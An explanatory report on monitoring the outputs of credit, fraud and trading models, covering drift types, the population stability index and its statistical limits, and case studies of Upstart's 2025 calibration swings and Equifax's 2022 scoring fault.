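# Monitoring the outputs of AI systems in credit scoring, fraud detection and trading

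## How models are used in lending, fraud control and trading, and how their outputs go wrong

Banks, credit bureaus and trading firms use statistical models to make large numbers of similar decisions, such as whether to lend to an applicant, let a card payment through, or buy or sell a security. The model turns what the firm knows about a case into a number, and the firm acts on that number, often before anyone has looked at it. Output monitoring means checking that these numbers are still right for as long as the model is in use. Testing before release cannot replace it, because the customers, software and data feeds around a model keep changing afterwards.

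Scoring cases by model is common. In a 2026 survey of 196 financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's conduct regulator, 86% reported using AI of some kind, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) lists fraud detection (58%) and credit risk modelling (54%) as the most common risk and compliance uses. Few of these models resemble a chatbot. None of the 13 banks that took part in European Central Bank (ECB) workshops in 2025 reported using generative AI for credit scoring or fraud detection, according to the ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025). Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025), in *AI's impact on banking*, add that these banks mainly use models built from decision trees, and use neural networks mostly for fraud detection. They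 warn against generalising from such a small sample.

### From input to label

A decision of this kind passes through five stages. The model receives inputs and returns a score. The firm compares the score with a cut-off, the value at which the decision changes, and takes an action. Later, the firm may learn what happened, and that outcome is called the label.

In an invented example, a person applies for a loan of €8,000. From the applicant's income, existing debts and record of past payments, the model estimates a 4% probability of default within twelve months. The lender's cut-off is 6%, so it grants the loan. A year later the lender knows whether the borrower defaulted, and this outcome is the label for the model's prediction. If the estimate had been 7%, the lender would have refused the loan and would have no label. Statisticians call this problem selective labels. In the ECB's sample,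 staff usually see the score and make the credit decision themselves, though banks often automate small retail loans.

A card payment goes through the same stages in a fraction of a second. *Explainability Solution Space* (Mestre, Albert and colleagues, 2026) describes what it calls a representative fraud model at an unnamed European bank. The model's figures are best taken as an illustration of scale. It has 87 inputs, including the amount, the distance from the cardholder's home region and the card's spending over the past hour, day and week. It must return a score within 200 milliseconds. If the score is above the cut-off, the bank blocks the payment or sends it to an analyst, depending on the amount and how clear the score is.

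The bank handles about 4.2 million payments a day, and about 3,360 of them (0.08%) are fraudulent. On test data, the model caught 83% of frauds, and 71% of its alarms were correct. If those rates hold in live use, the model would catch about 2,800 frauds a day, miss about 570 and stop about 1,140 genuine payments.

Labels showing which payments were fraudulent arrive slowly. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) reports measurements from a working system in which the bank had blocked only 1% of defrauded cards within an hour of the first fraud and 30% within a day, and took a week to ten days to block the large majority. *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) explains that labels are slow because investigators have time to check only some of the alerts, and the bank depends on customers to report fraud that raised no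 alert. Some customers rarely read their statements.

In trading, suppose a model forecasts that a share will rise 0.3% over the next hour. The firm buys whenever the forecast exceeds 0.2%, its estimate of trading costs. The market price an hour later provides the label, whether or not the firm traded. A single label is weak evidence of the model's accuracy because most short-term price movement is noise. A model that predicts the direction correctly 52% of the time may be useful, but it takes about 2,500 independent forecasts for that success rate to be two standard errors above the 50% expected by chance.

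| | Loan application | Card payment | Trading forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | Depends on the lender; far below payments | About 4.2 million a day in the illustration | Depends on the strategy |
| Time to decide | Seconds if automated, days if a person decides | 200 milliseconds in the illustration | From a fraction of a second to days |
| Label delay | Months; no label after a refusal | Mostly up to ten days; no label if nobody notices the fraud | The forecast's horizon, here one hour |
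| Cost of a wrong output | An unpaid loan, or a refusal to someone who would have repaid | Stolen money, or a genuine customer turned away | A trading loss, which grows with each further order |
| Who can reverse it | The lender can reconsider a refusal, but cannot easily recall money it has paid out | An analyst can lift a block; a dispute can lead to a refund | Usually nobody: the firm has to trade out at the new price, though an exchange may cancel some plainly mistaken trades |

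Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls the wait for the label the blind period. Regulated firms also need time to validate and install a corrected model, and Solozobov puts the interval between first suspicion and confirmation at six months or longer in some cases. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) explains that a performance estimate from the available labels is merely out of date if neither the model's decision nor the outcome affects which labels arrive and when. The estimate becomes biased if either one does, which is normal in lending and card fraud.

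### Output integrity and three ways of losing it

An output has integrity when it is the one the approved model would give on accurate, current inputs. A score can still have integrity if it gives a borrower a 4% chance of default and the borrower defaults, since about four in a hundred such borrowers are expected to. A firm can establish a loss of integrity by rerunning the approved model on verified inputs, or by comparing scores with outcomes over many cases.

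Drift is a change in the world after a model is built. Suppose a lender built its model in good years, and a recession then doubles the default rate among self-employed borrowers whose incomes and debts look the same as before. The model still predicts a 6% default rate for them, but their actual default rate is now 12%. The model has not changed since the lender approved it, but that approval was based on data from the good years, which no longer supports the way the lender is using the score.

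A fault is an accidental change in the computation. For example, if a software update leaves the existing-debts field empty and the program fills it with zero, the program will score an applicant who owes €30,000 as if they owed nothing.

Manipulation is a deliberate change to a model's inputs, parameters or feedback. For example, a bank employee might take bribes to mark confirmed frauds at one shop as genuine. After the next retraining, the model would give payments at that shop low fraud scores.

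Drift, faults and manipulation need different repairs. After drift, a lender may need to retrain the model or move the cut-off. After a fault, it must fix the program and rescore the affected people. Retraining would be a mistake in that case because it would fit the new model to the false zeros. After manipulation, the firm must work out who had access to the data and which data it can still trust.

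The three can look alike from outside. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, a review of 136 works by Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025), groups drifted data, corrupted inputs and malicious inputs as "out-of-distribution" data, meaning inputs unlike those in training. A monitor that compares live inputs with training inputs may raise the same alarm for each. Changes in a model's parameters are easier to diagnose. Singh and colleagues report that none of the 13 banks lets a model go on learning after deployment, so the parameters should stay identical between releases. If they change, the cause is a fault or manipulation rather than drift.

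### Three kinds of drift, in one small example

Write X for the inputs and Y for the outcome, default or repayment. P(X) is then the mix of applicants, P(Y|X) the default rate among applicants with given inputs, and P(Y) the default rate overall, also called the base rate. Covariate drift is a change in P(X), and concept drift is a change in P(Y|X). The base rate is the average of the group default rates, weighted by the mix:

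P(Y) = Σ P(Y|X = x) · P(X = x)

In this example, X has only two values, salaried and self-employed. Last year 80% of borrowers were salaried and defaulted at 2%, and 20% were self-employed and defaulted at 6%. The base rate was 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 6% = 2.8%. The model learned these rates and scores the two groups at 2% and 6%. The rows below the first show four changes.

| | Self-employed share | Default rate, salaried | Default rate, self-employed | Base rate P(Y) |
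|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | 20% | 2% | 6% | 2.8% |
| Covariate drift | 50% | 2% | 6% | 4.0% |
| Concept drift | 20% | 2% | 12% | 4.0% |
| Concept drift, same base rate | 20% | 1% | 10% | 2.8% |
| Base-rate shift, same borrower profiles | 20.3% | 2.9% | 8.5% | 4.0% |

Under covariate drift, where the mix of applicants, P(X), changes, the default rate rises from 2.8% to 4.0% and every score is still correct. Under concept drift, where the chance that a given kind of applicant defaults, P(Y|X), changes, the default rate also rises to 4.0%, but the score for the self-employed is half of what it should be. A lender that watches only its overall default rate, P(Y), cannot tell the two apart. In *Characterizing Concept Drift*, Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015) state the general rule that P(Y) cannot change unless P(X) or P(Y|X) does.

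The converse does not hold. In the fourth row, both groups' default rates have changed, but the mix of applicants and the overall default rate have not. *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025) tracks lending data from a 2015 baseline and usefully separates changes in the inputs from changes in the default rate, but neither changes in this row. According to *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022), a change in one of these distributions forces a change in at least one other. Here P(X|Y), the make-up of the defaulters, also changes, with the self-employed rising from 43% of defaulters to 71%. The lender needs labels to detect this change.

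The last row is a base-rate shift in the strict sense of *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020): P(Y) changes while the group profiles of defaulters and repayers stay the same. Every borrower's odds of default rise by the same factor, about 1.45, so the model still ranks borrowers correctly. But a borrower with a score of 6%, right at the cut-off, now has a true risk of 8.5%. Writers use the terms for these shifts inconsistently. Webb and colleagues use "concept drift" for any change in the joint distribution P(X, Y), and they give "prior probability shift" as a name for a change in P(Y|X), whereas other writers use it for a change in P(Y).

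Once loan outcomes are known, a lender can apply last year's default rates to this year's mix of borrowers. Under covariate drift, the half-and-half mix gives 4.0%, so the change in mix explains the whole rise. In the first concept-drift row, the same calculation gives 2.8%, so the remaining 1.2 points must come from a change in P(Y|X).

*A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (Wang, 2026) turns this kind of reasoning into a procedure for validating credit models. It uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, the largest gap between the cumulative score distributions of borrowers who repay and borrowers who default. Wang first resamples the older and current data to test whether the fall in KS is larger than chance would produce and large enough to breach the bank's threshold. Wang then reweights the older data to match the current mix of products, and then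 the current mix of inputs. Only the fall that remains after accounting for these changes counts as evidence against the model itself.

The order is sensible because it keeps a bank from rebuilding a model when its cases have only become harder. However, Wang's evidence comes from simulations, and the examples above show two limits. KS does not change in the last row of the table because it measures the separation between the two groups, regardless of their sizes. False zeros in the debts field would also look, at least partly, like an influx of applicants without debts, so the procedure could record a fault as covariate drift.

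### Anomalies in payments and anomalies in scores

"Anomaly detection" in finance usually means looking for odd customer behaviour. The European Banking Authority (EBA, 2025) reports that banks' uses of AI include detecting unusual amounts, frequencies and counterparties that may indicate fraud or operational errors. Output monitoring applies similar statistics to the fraud model's scores.

The fraud model in the illustration raises about 3,900 alarms on an ordinary day. If it raises only 400 one day, that count is anomalous even if every individual payment looks normal, and a search for odd payments may find nothing. Fraud may have fallen that day, but a broken input feed is the more likely explanation, and some 3,000 frauds may be going through. A real wave of fraud would trigger both the detector that looks for odd payments and the one that tracks the alarm count, even though the model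 was working perfectly.

### Where a person can step in

The first check on a model comes before release, when someone independent of the developers tests it and approves or rejects it. Because the ECB's banks freeze their models after deployment, every intended change goes through this check again. UK firms appear to put more effort into this stage than into later ones. Legal 500 notes that in the Bank of England and FCA survey, data controls before deployment were more common than continued monitoring and review.

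A person can also intervene in a single case, as when a loan officer overrules a score or an analyst releases a blocked payment. A card payment decision made in 200 milliseconds leaves no time for human review, so people can review it only after the block. The meaning of "human in the loop" also varies. At some of the banks in the ECB workshops, it meant only explaining a credit decision to a customer who asked. Firms are warier of AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own. Fewer than 10% of respondents to the UK survey expected agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or start payments, even counting planned deployments, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026).

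When a monitor raises an alarm about the scores as a whole, someone with the authority to act has to decide whether the alarm is real and whether the model may keep running. The National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* recounts that in October 2026 the FCA reported that some firms had put AI tools into use before settling who was responsible for them, and that there was no clear route for escalation when risks emerged.

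A trading firm's last resort is the kill switch, which immediately cancels its open orders and stops new ones. The AI Consortium's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record that members of this Bank of England forum favoured a similar control, circuit breakers defined in advance, for certain higher-risk uses. Outside trading, it is less obvious what should happen when a model is switched off. If the bank in the illustration switched off its fraud model and let every payment through, it would admit about 3,360 frauds a day, compared with the 570 it now misses. If it blocked every payment, it would turn away 4.2 million. A bank has to choose a fallback in advance, but few of the 13 banks told the ECB that they had an explicit one.

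## Credit scores over time: the population stability index

A lender usually waits a year or more to learn whether a borrower's score was right, but it has the scores immediately, so the routine check on a credit model starts with them. Each month, the lender compares its current scores with those from the data it used to build the model. It usually summarizes the difference as a single number, the population stability index (PSI).

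The model is often a scorecard, which gives points for each thing the lender knows about an applicant, such as income or the number of recent credit enquiries, and converts the total into a probability of default.

### The monthly report

Fair4All Finance's *RM09 Model Monitoring Policy* (2024), a guide for smaller UK lenders such as credit unions, describes the usual contents of a monitoring report. Most lenders produce one every month, though a committee may review it only once a quarter. One chart tracks the PSI up to the latest month. Others show how well the scores separate defaulters from repayers and whether the predicted default rate matches the actual one. These charts need outcomes, which typically take 12 to 18 months, so their newest points describe people who applied at least a year ago. The report can also show how many applicants the lender accepted in each score band and how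 often staff overrode the score.

The guide suggests leaving some records, such as accounts with missing scores, out of the comparison, but this can hide a fault. If a broken data feed leaves 5% of applicants without a score and the lender drops them before calculating the PSI, the index may not change. The report should therefore give the number of excluded records next to the PSI.

### Calculating the index

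The lender sorts its cases into score bands and compares two shares for each band. The reference share, e, usually comes from the data used to develop the model, and a is the current share. Then

PSI = Σ (a − e) ln(a/e)

summed over the bands. A band adds nothing if its share has not changed. Otherwise it adds a positive amount, because a − e and ln(a/e) always have the same sign. In this invented example, each of five bands held 20% of borrowers when the lender built the model.

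| Predicted default rate in the band | Reference share e | Current share a | (a − e) ln(a/e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 15% | 0.0144 |
| 4% | 20% | 18% | 0.0021 |
| 3% | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| 2% | 20% | 22% | 0.0019 |
| 1% | 20% | 25% | 0.0112 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.0296 |

The PSI is about 0.030. By the usual limits, a value below 0.10 means the population is stable, a value from 0.10 to 0.25 should be investigated, and a higher value may mean a new model is needed. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces these limits to an example in a 1994 textbook by E. M. Lewis, and objects that they correspond to no defined size of shift and don't account for sampling error.

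The PSI measures how much the mix of borrowers has changed, but not whether it has become more or less risky. Here the mix has improved, and the average predicted default rate has fallen from 3.0% to 2.76%. If the shares had moved the other way, leaving 25% of borrowers in the riskiest band, the average would have risen to 3.24% and the PSI would still be 0.030.

The choice of reference also matters, because the PSI grows roughly with the square of the shift. If the change in the table built up evenly over twelve months, a lender that compared each month only with the one before would get a PSI of about 0.0002 every time and miss the change.

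### How large the PSI gets by chance

Two samples from the same population never match exactly, so the PSI is above zero even when nothing has changed. For small changes, ln(a/e) is close to (a − e)/e, which makes the PSI close to Σ (a − e)²/e, the quantity in Pearson's chi-square test. With n current cases, m reference cases, B bands and no real change,

PSI ≈ (1/n + 1/m) × χ²(B − 1)

where χ²(B − 1) is a chi-square variable with B − 1 degrees of freedom. Its average is B − 1. With five bands it stays below 9.49 in 95% of samples, so the 95% limit for two samples of 10,000 is 0.0002 × 9.49, or 0.0019. For two samples of 100 it is 0.02 × 9.49, or 0.19.

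| Cases in each sample | Average PSI by chance, 5 bands | 95% limit, 5 bands | 95% limit, 10 bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| 1,000 | 0.008 | 0.019 | 0.034 |
| 10,000 | 0.0008 | 0.0019 | 0.0034 |

The example's PSI of 0.030 is nearly sixteen times the chance limit for samples of 10,000 cases each, so the change is almost certainly real. With samples of 100, a PSI of 0.030 could easily arise by chance. If a lender used samples that small and nothing had changed, the PSI would still exceed the 0.10 limit about 29% of the time with five bands, and the 0.25 limit about 19% of the time with ten.

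Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, pointed out that banks use PSI limits of 0.10 and 0.25 without considering how often they produce false alarms or miss changes. A false alarm can lead to a needless internal investigation or Federal Reserve audit. Yurdakul and Naranjo later showed that a rescaled PSI approaches the chi-square distribution as samples grow, and they proposed limits that depend on the sample size and the number of bands.

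Potgieter and colleagues tested the fixed limits on a million simulated datasets for each setting, treating the reference shares as known. With 50 borrowers and no real change, the PSI reached 0.25 in 2.3% of datasets with five bands and in 24% with ten. They then simulated a moderate shift, with a true PSI of 0.1. With 500 borrowers, the PSI reached 0.25 in at most 0.03% of datasets. They count this as a failure to signal a rebuild, but it is weaker evidence against the limits than the first result, because a true value of 0.1 only calls for investigation under Lewis's scheme and a large sample should therefore seldom reach 0.25.

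### Statistically real changes that do not matter

At large lenders, even very small changes can exceed limits based on chance. In *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023), du Pisanie, Allison and colleagues take a sample of 100,000 customers in which the share of men has risen from 50.0% to 50.5%. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test comparing the old and new populations rejects stability with a p-value of 0.15%. Du Pisanie and colleagues expect most practitioners to say that such a small change does not make the input unstable. A bank that rescores millions of customers each month would get such alarms constantly.

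In *On testing the hypothesis of population stability for credit risk scorecards* (2020), du Pisanie and Visagie had already restated the question as whether the shift is larger than the lender is willing to accept. They measure the shift by the largest relative change in any band, max |a − e|/e, and the lender sets the limit, which is 20% in their example. The measure's weakness is that small bands dominate it. In a later simulation by du Pisanie and colleagues, an income band that grew by chance from 3% to 3.7% of customers was enough to make income look unstable.

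That 2023 review adds two measures that do not depend on sample size. One is an average effect size, Σ e|a − e|/√(e(1 − e)), with a suggested limit of 0.1. The other is the overlap, Σ min(a, e), which is easy to explain to a board because an overlap of 93% means that 7% of the population has changed band. The limit of 0.1 is no firmer than Lewis's. In one of the review's simulations, it missed several changes that du Pisanie and colleagues had built in, and they had to lower it to 0.05 to find them.

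Potgieter and colleagues propose the population resemblance statistic (PRS), equal to Σ (a − e)²/e. Its limits are set so that every band can deviate by a tolerance δ before the lender acts. Exceeding the lower limit calls for closer monitoring, and exceeding the higher one calls for a rebuild. The table applies all these measures to the five-band example, with 10,000 cases in each sample.

| Measure | Value | Limit | Result |
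|---|---|---|---|
| PSI, customary limits | 0.030 | 0.10 | Stable |
| PSI, 95% chance limit | 0.030 | 0.0019 | Changed |
| Largest relative change | 25% | 20% | Changed |
| Effect size | 0.07 | 0.10 | No material change |
| Overlap | 93% | None proposed | 7% changed band |
| PRS, with the settings its inventors used on bank data | 0.029 | 0.0013 | Rebuild |

The PRS gives the most drastic result because of how Potgieter and colleagues set the tolerance, δ. On the bank data they used 0.7 times the standard error of a band's share, so the tolerance shrinks as the portfolio grows. For 10,000 borrowers in 20 bands, it is only 0.15 percentage points. With the same settings, the PRS would also indicate a rebuild when the share of men changes from 50.0% to 50.5%, which is what the practitioners object to. The PRS is more useful if the lender chooses a tolerance on business grounds and keeps it fixed.

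A sensible lender would use the chance limit to decide whether a shift is real and then estimate its effect on expected defaults. In the example, the average predicted default rate falls by 0.24 percentage points, or 24 fewer expected defaults per 10,000 loans. This change matters for budgeting but is no reason to replace the model if the loans in each band still default at the predicted rate.

### Single inputs

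The same formula works for a single input, with income ranges or application channels in place of score bands. This helps the lender find which input is behind a shift in scores, and it can also reveal input changes that offset each other in the score. Du Pisanie and colleagues simulated 10,000 customers with ten inputs and changed two of them. Customers made fewer credit enquiries, which lowered their predicted risk, and held more cards with other lenders, which raised it. The PSI was 0.095 for enquiries and 0.205 for cards, but only 0.019 for the groups of predicted default probability. The average prediction fell only from 9.92% to 9.69%.

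The usual limits can be too loose here as well. In another of their simulations, six inputs each shifted by about five percentage points and the average predicted default rate rose from 9.92% to 10.67%, yet the PSI of each input stayed below 0.025. An empty category, by contrast, makes the PSI overstate the change. One range of outstanding balances had no customers in the development data and a handful in the new data, so the formula divided by zero and the PSI was infinite, even though the two distributions overlapped by 99%. Merging the empty range with its neighbour avoids this.

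A high PSI for an input can mean that the customers have changed or that the input now measures something else. Du Pisanie and colleagues imagine a new lender that checks everybody's credit record for marketing purposes. Each check adds an enquiry to the customer's record, so every customer looks riskier although nobody's finances have changed. The timing can help distinguish the two causes. A slow rise suggests a changing population. Fair4All Finance notes that a sudden step may come from a new lending policy or a data problem. A lender that marks software releases and policy changes on the chart can see whether the step coincides with one of them. The index is of little use when a fault alters only a small share of scores, as happened at Equifax in 2022.

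### Once loans mature

Once outcomes are known, the lender can test calibration by comparing predicted and actual defaults in each band. It can also test rank-ordering, which is whether borrowers with riskier scores still default more often. The next example has 2,000 matured loans in each of the five bands, so the PSI is zero throughout.

| Band | Predicted default rate | Actual rate in a bad year | Actual rate when the ranking fades |
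|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest | 5% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| Second | 4% | 6.0% | 3.25% |
| Third | 3% | 4.5% | 3.0% |
| Fourth | 2% | 3.0% | 2.75% |
| Safest | 1% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| All loans | 3% | 4.5% | 3.0% |
| Gini | 27% | 28% | 7% |
| KS | 21% | 21% | 5% |

In the bad year, borrowers in every band default at one and a half times the predicted rate, so the scores are badly calibrated but rank borrowers as well as before. In the last column, the scores are of little use for predicting who will default. A lender that checked only the total would miss this, because the overall default rate is exactly as predicted.

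The Gini coefficient measures ranking, as the KS statistic does. Starting from the riskiest band, let B be the cumulative share of all defaulters and G the cumulative share of all repayers. In the predicted column, the two riskiest bands hold 60% of defaulters and 39% of repayers, so KS is 21 points. The Gini coefficient uses the whole curve:

Gini = 1 − Σ (Bᵢ − Bᵢ₋₁)(Gᵢ + Gᵢ₋₁)

The Gini coefficient is 0 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one. The formula in Fair4All Finance's guide has a minus sign in the second bracket, apparently by mistake. With that sign, a useless score split into five equal bands would get 0.8 instead of 0.

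Chance affects these checks too. The guide's worked example sets warning lines 10% above and below the predicted default rate. A lender that makes 500 loans a month with a 4% default risk expects 20 defaults, with a standard deviation of 4.4, so chance alone would put the default rate outside the lines in more than half of all months. The guide also offers 90% confidence intervals, which widen when there are fewer loans. In the riskiest band above, the interval runs from about 4.2% to 5.8%, so an actual rate of 7.5% is well outside it. But a lender that tests five bands this way has about a 41% chance of at least one false alarm, and the chance is higher if a downturn makes borrowers default together.

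A lender that cannot wait a year can use an earlier indicator. Fair4All Finance suggests counting borrowers who fall two payments behind within six months. This allows the lender to check half a year sooner, but it measures something slightly different from default.

### After a breach

When a measure crosses its limit, the lender first has to find the cause. Yurdakul lists some innocent causes, such as a change in the economy, regulation or the lender's strategy. If a new product has brought in different customers and the scores are still accurate for them, the lender can leave the model as it is.

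Recalibration suits the bad year in the table. In a scorecard built with logistic regression, the lender can multiply everyone's odds of default by the same factor. The overall odds rose from 3.0/97.0 to 4.5/95.5, a factor of 1.52. This raises a 5% prediction to 7.4% and a 1% prediction to 1.5%, close to the actual rates. A lender with a 6% cut-off will now refuse new applicants in the riskiest band. Recalibration doesn't change the ranking, so it can't fix the last column, where the ranking has weakened. There the lender needs to rebuild the scorecard with newer data and perhaps different inputs.

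A rebuild takes time, and in the meantime the lender may adjust scores by hand. For example, if a large local employer closes, the lender might double the predicted default rate for applicants from that town. Manual adjustments can take account of information that is not yet in the data. But an adjusted score is no longer the approved model's output, and a report based on adjusted scores will hide the model's errors. The lender should therefore store both the original and adjusted scores and give every adjustment an end date.

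### Upstart in 2025: a fault or a correct response?

Upstart is a US company whose models approve and price consumer loans for banks and other investors. In the third quarter of 2025, its conversion rate, the number of loans divided by the number of genuine rate enquiries, fell to 20.6% from 23.9% in the previous quarter. Upstart had just begun to include home-loan enquiries in the figure, but said this changed it by less than half a percentage point (Upstart, 2025). At the previous quarter's rate, the same enquiries would have led to about 69,000 more loans than the 428,000 it made.

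In Upstart's *UPST Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), executives blamed the fall mainly on the model's response to economic signals. The company's index of economic risk had risen over the summer and then fallen back. The model responded by approving fewer people, raising interest rates and sometimes offering smaller loans. Chief executive Dave Girouard said the model was "maybe overreacting", but called its caution "a feature, not a bug". Paul Gu, the chief technology officer, attributed part of the reaction to sampling error. He expected changes in the calibration method to halve the unwanted monthly swings in conversion.

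Sampling error can change which applicants are approved. Suppose a lender rescales its scores every month to match the default rate among 10,000 recent loans. If the true rate is 4%, the standard error is 0.2 points, so the sample could show 4.4% when nothing has changed. The lender would then raise every score by a tenth. An applicant at 5.6% would move to 6.2% and be refused if the cut-off were 6%. Pooling four months of data would halve the error, but the lender would then react more slowly to a real recession.

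With the announcement, Upstart cut its revenue forecast for the year from about $1.055 billion to $1.035 billion, and its shares fell 9.7% the next day. An analyst quoted in American Banker's *Upstart stock drops as AI model 'overreacts' to macro signals* found the explanation confusing and out of line with the wider market. In April 2026 an investor sued. Dunn (2026) alleges in *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Federal Securities Laws* that the model, Model 22, frequently overreacted and that Upstart misled investors about its accuracy. These claims are unproven. Bloomberg Government's *Lending Platform Upstart Sued Again Over AI Performance on Risks* (2026) describes the case as at least the second securities suit over the company's risk algorithms.

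The conversion rate alone cannot show whether the model was wrong, because it also depends on who applies. Gu said that marketing had brought in people who were somewhat less likely to get or take a loan. Upstart could separate the effect of the model's calibration from that of the applicant mix by scoring the same applications with its June and August calibrations and comparing the approvals.

Upstart's other evidence is also inconclusive. Gu said that the model's separation, its ability to rank borrowers, was the best it had ever been, but separation would be the same if every score were a tenth too high. The executives cited exceptionally strong credit performance. The summer's loans were at most a few months old by then, and a model that overestimated risk would also produce low default rates.

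Girouard said that "we don't overrule the model", so Upstart changed how it calibrates the scores instead of making manual adjustments. The best test of whether that change was needed is to compare predicted and actual defaults, band by band, for the loans made that summer. If far fewer borrowers defaulted than the model predicted, it had overestimated the risk. Upstart has no repayment outcomes for the people it turned away, but it does for the loans it made at higher rates, which were at least a year old by October 2026.

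## Equifax's wrong credit scores in 2022

For three weeks in the spring of 2022, Equifax, one of the three large US credit bureaus, sold lenders wrong credit scores. Credit bureaus collect records of people's loans, cards and payments, and sell reports and scores based on them. A software change caused the errors, which affected too small a share of scores to stand out in a population stability index. Scoring a thousand people with both the old and the new software would almost certainly have revealed them. A higher US credit score means a safer borrower, whereas a higher default probability, the measure used so far, means a riskier one.

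### A date that stopped moving

Equifax calculated the affected scores on its Online Model Server. The server turned a person's credit record into attributes, and a scoring formula turned the attributes into a score. National Mortgage Professional's *Equifax Telling Lenders Of Potential Errors In Credit Scores* (2022) reported that the attributes that may have been wrong included the number of credit enquiries in the past month and the age of the oldest account. The article relied on an unnamed source in the credit resale business.

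Both depend on the current date. According to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB)'s *Consent Order* (2025), a code change on 17 March 2022 made certain scoring models use a fixed date instead of the current one. The CFPB found that Equifax had introduced "test code" into the live system. The CFPB did not disclose the fixed date, but suppose it was 1 January 2022 and someone applied for a loan on 30 March.

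| Attribute | Correct value | Value with the date stuck | Likely effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age of oldest account, opened 1 February 2020 | 25 months | 23 months | Lower, if the scorecard gives more points from 24 months |
| Enquiries in the past month, all made in mid-March | 3 | 0, because the program searches December | Higher |

An applicant with a twelve-year-old account and no recent enquiries would probably keep the same score, because a scorecard assigns the same points to every value within a range. One date that fails to update can therefore raise some scores, lower others and leave most unchanged.

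The scores were wrong because sound scoring formulas received wrong attributes as inputs. The CFPB cites the formulas of FICO, whose scores many US lenders use, as an example. A check for altered model parameters would have found nothing, and rerunning the model on the same attributes would have produced the same wrong score. Equifax (2022) said that the information in credit reports did not change, so people who checked their own report would have found nothing to dispute. Equifax also sold some of the wrong attributes directly, so scores that other companies built from them may have been wrong too.

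### How many scores changed

In August 2022, Equifax said that fewer than 300,000 consumers had seen their score shift by 25 points or more. The CFPB later reported, based on Equifax's own analysis, that scores were at least 10 points too low for over 600,000 people and at least 25 points too low for 139,000. The CFPB counted only scores that were too low, whereas Equifax counted shifts among people seeking credit, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022) noted that scores had moved in both directions.

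If the two counts cover the same people, up to about 160,000 may have had scores at least 25 points too high. Those applicants had no reason to complain, but their lenders took on more risk than they knew.

Two other counts have different scopes. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Assurance of Voluntary Compliance* (2024), a settlement with Equifax, counts score drops of any size in Pennsylvania. Lawyers in a class action estimate the number of people with any affected score or attribute, according to Fox 5 DC's *Deadline nears to claim payment from Equifax's $100M credit score settlement* (2026).

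| Number of people | What it counts |
|---|---|
| About 4 million | Any change, up or down, in a score or attribute that Equifax reported to a third party |
| Over 600,000 | Falls of 10 points or more |
| Fewer than 300,000 | Shifts of 25 points or more among people seeking credit |
| 139,000 | Falls of 25 points or more |
| About 51,000 | Falls of any size among credit-seeking Pennsylvanians, leaving out "soft" enquiries, which do not appear on a credit report |

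The share of scores that changed matters more for monitoring. According to National Mortgage Professional's source, Equifax told resellers that about 88% of the mortgage scores from the server were unaffected. Fewer than 9% changed by 10 points or less, fewer than 3% by 11 to 20 points, and fewer than 1% by more than 20. The share may have been higher elsewhere. A letter to Equifax from Senator Warren's office cites a big bank where 18% of applicants had wrong scores, with an average swing of 8 points.

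### Why a distribution check can miss this

Suppose a bureau sorts people into ten score bands that each hold 10% of them. A fault then lowers the scores of 4% of the people in every band, enough to move them down one band. The affected people in the lowest band lose points but stay in that band.

| Score band | Share before | Move down and out | Arrive from above | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
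| Safest | 10% | 0.4% | 0 | 9.6% |
| Each of the eight middle bands | 10% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 10% |
| Riskiest | 10% | 0 | 0.4% | 10.4% |

Only the end bands change in size, because every middle band gains as many people as it loses. The PSI is 0.004 × ln(1.04) + 0.004 × ln(1/0.96), or about 0.0003. The usual limit of 0.10 is about 300 times higher. The 95% limit for chance variation between two samples of 100,000 is also slightly higher, at about 0.00034.

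A bureau that used the chance limit might still get an alarm, because random variation in the two samples adds to the effect of the fault. The measured PSI would exceed the limit in roughly four out of five comparisons of this size, but in only about one in nine with samples of 10,000. However, ordinary changes in who applies for credit could easily set off the same alarm.

The check is less sensitive when scores move both ways. If 2% of each band fell by one band and 2% rose by one, every band would keep exactly 10% and the PSI would be zero. Monthly reports weaken the check further. The Equifax fault began on 17 March, so a report for March would have mixed about two weeks of scores from before the fault with two weeks from during it. That would cut the shift in the example by half and the PSI by about three quarters.

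Waiting to see whether borrowers repaid their loans would not have helped either, because the wrong scores came from three weeks in 2022 and would have been a small part of the data by the time the loans matured.

### Test records with known answers

A known-answer test uses invented credit records with correct attributes and scores worked out in advance. The bureau runs these records through the live system after every release, and preferably every day. Any difference from the stored answers indicates a fault. If a fault affects a share p of records and the bureau picks n test records at random, the chance that the test misses it is (1 − p)ⁿ.

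| Share of records affected | Chance that 100 random records miss the fault | Records needed to cut that chance to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 0.0003% | 37 |
| 4% | 1.7% | 113 |
| 0.5% | 61% | 919 |

A hundred random records would be enough to catch the fault in the example, but random selection is a poor way to find rare errors. It is better to write records with values around each threshold, such as accounts that are 23, 24 and 25 months old.

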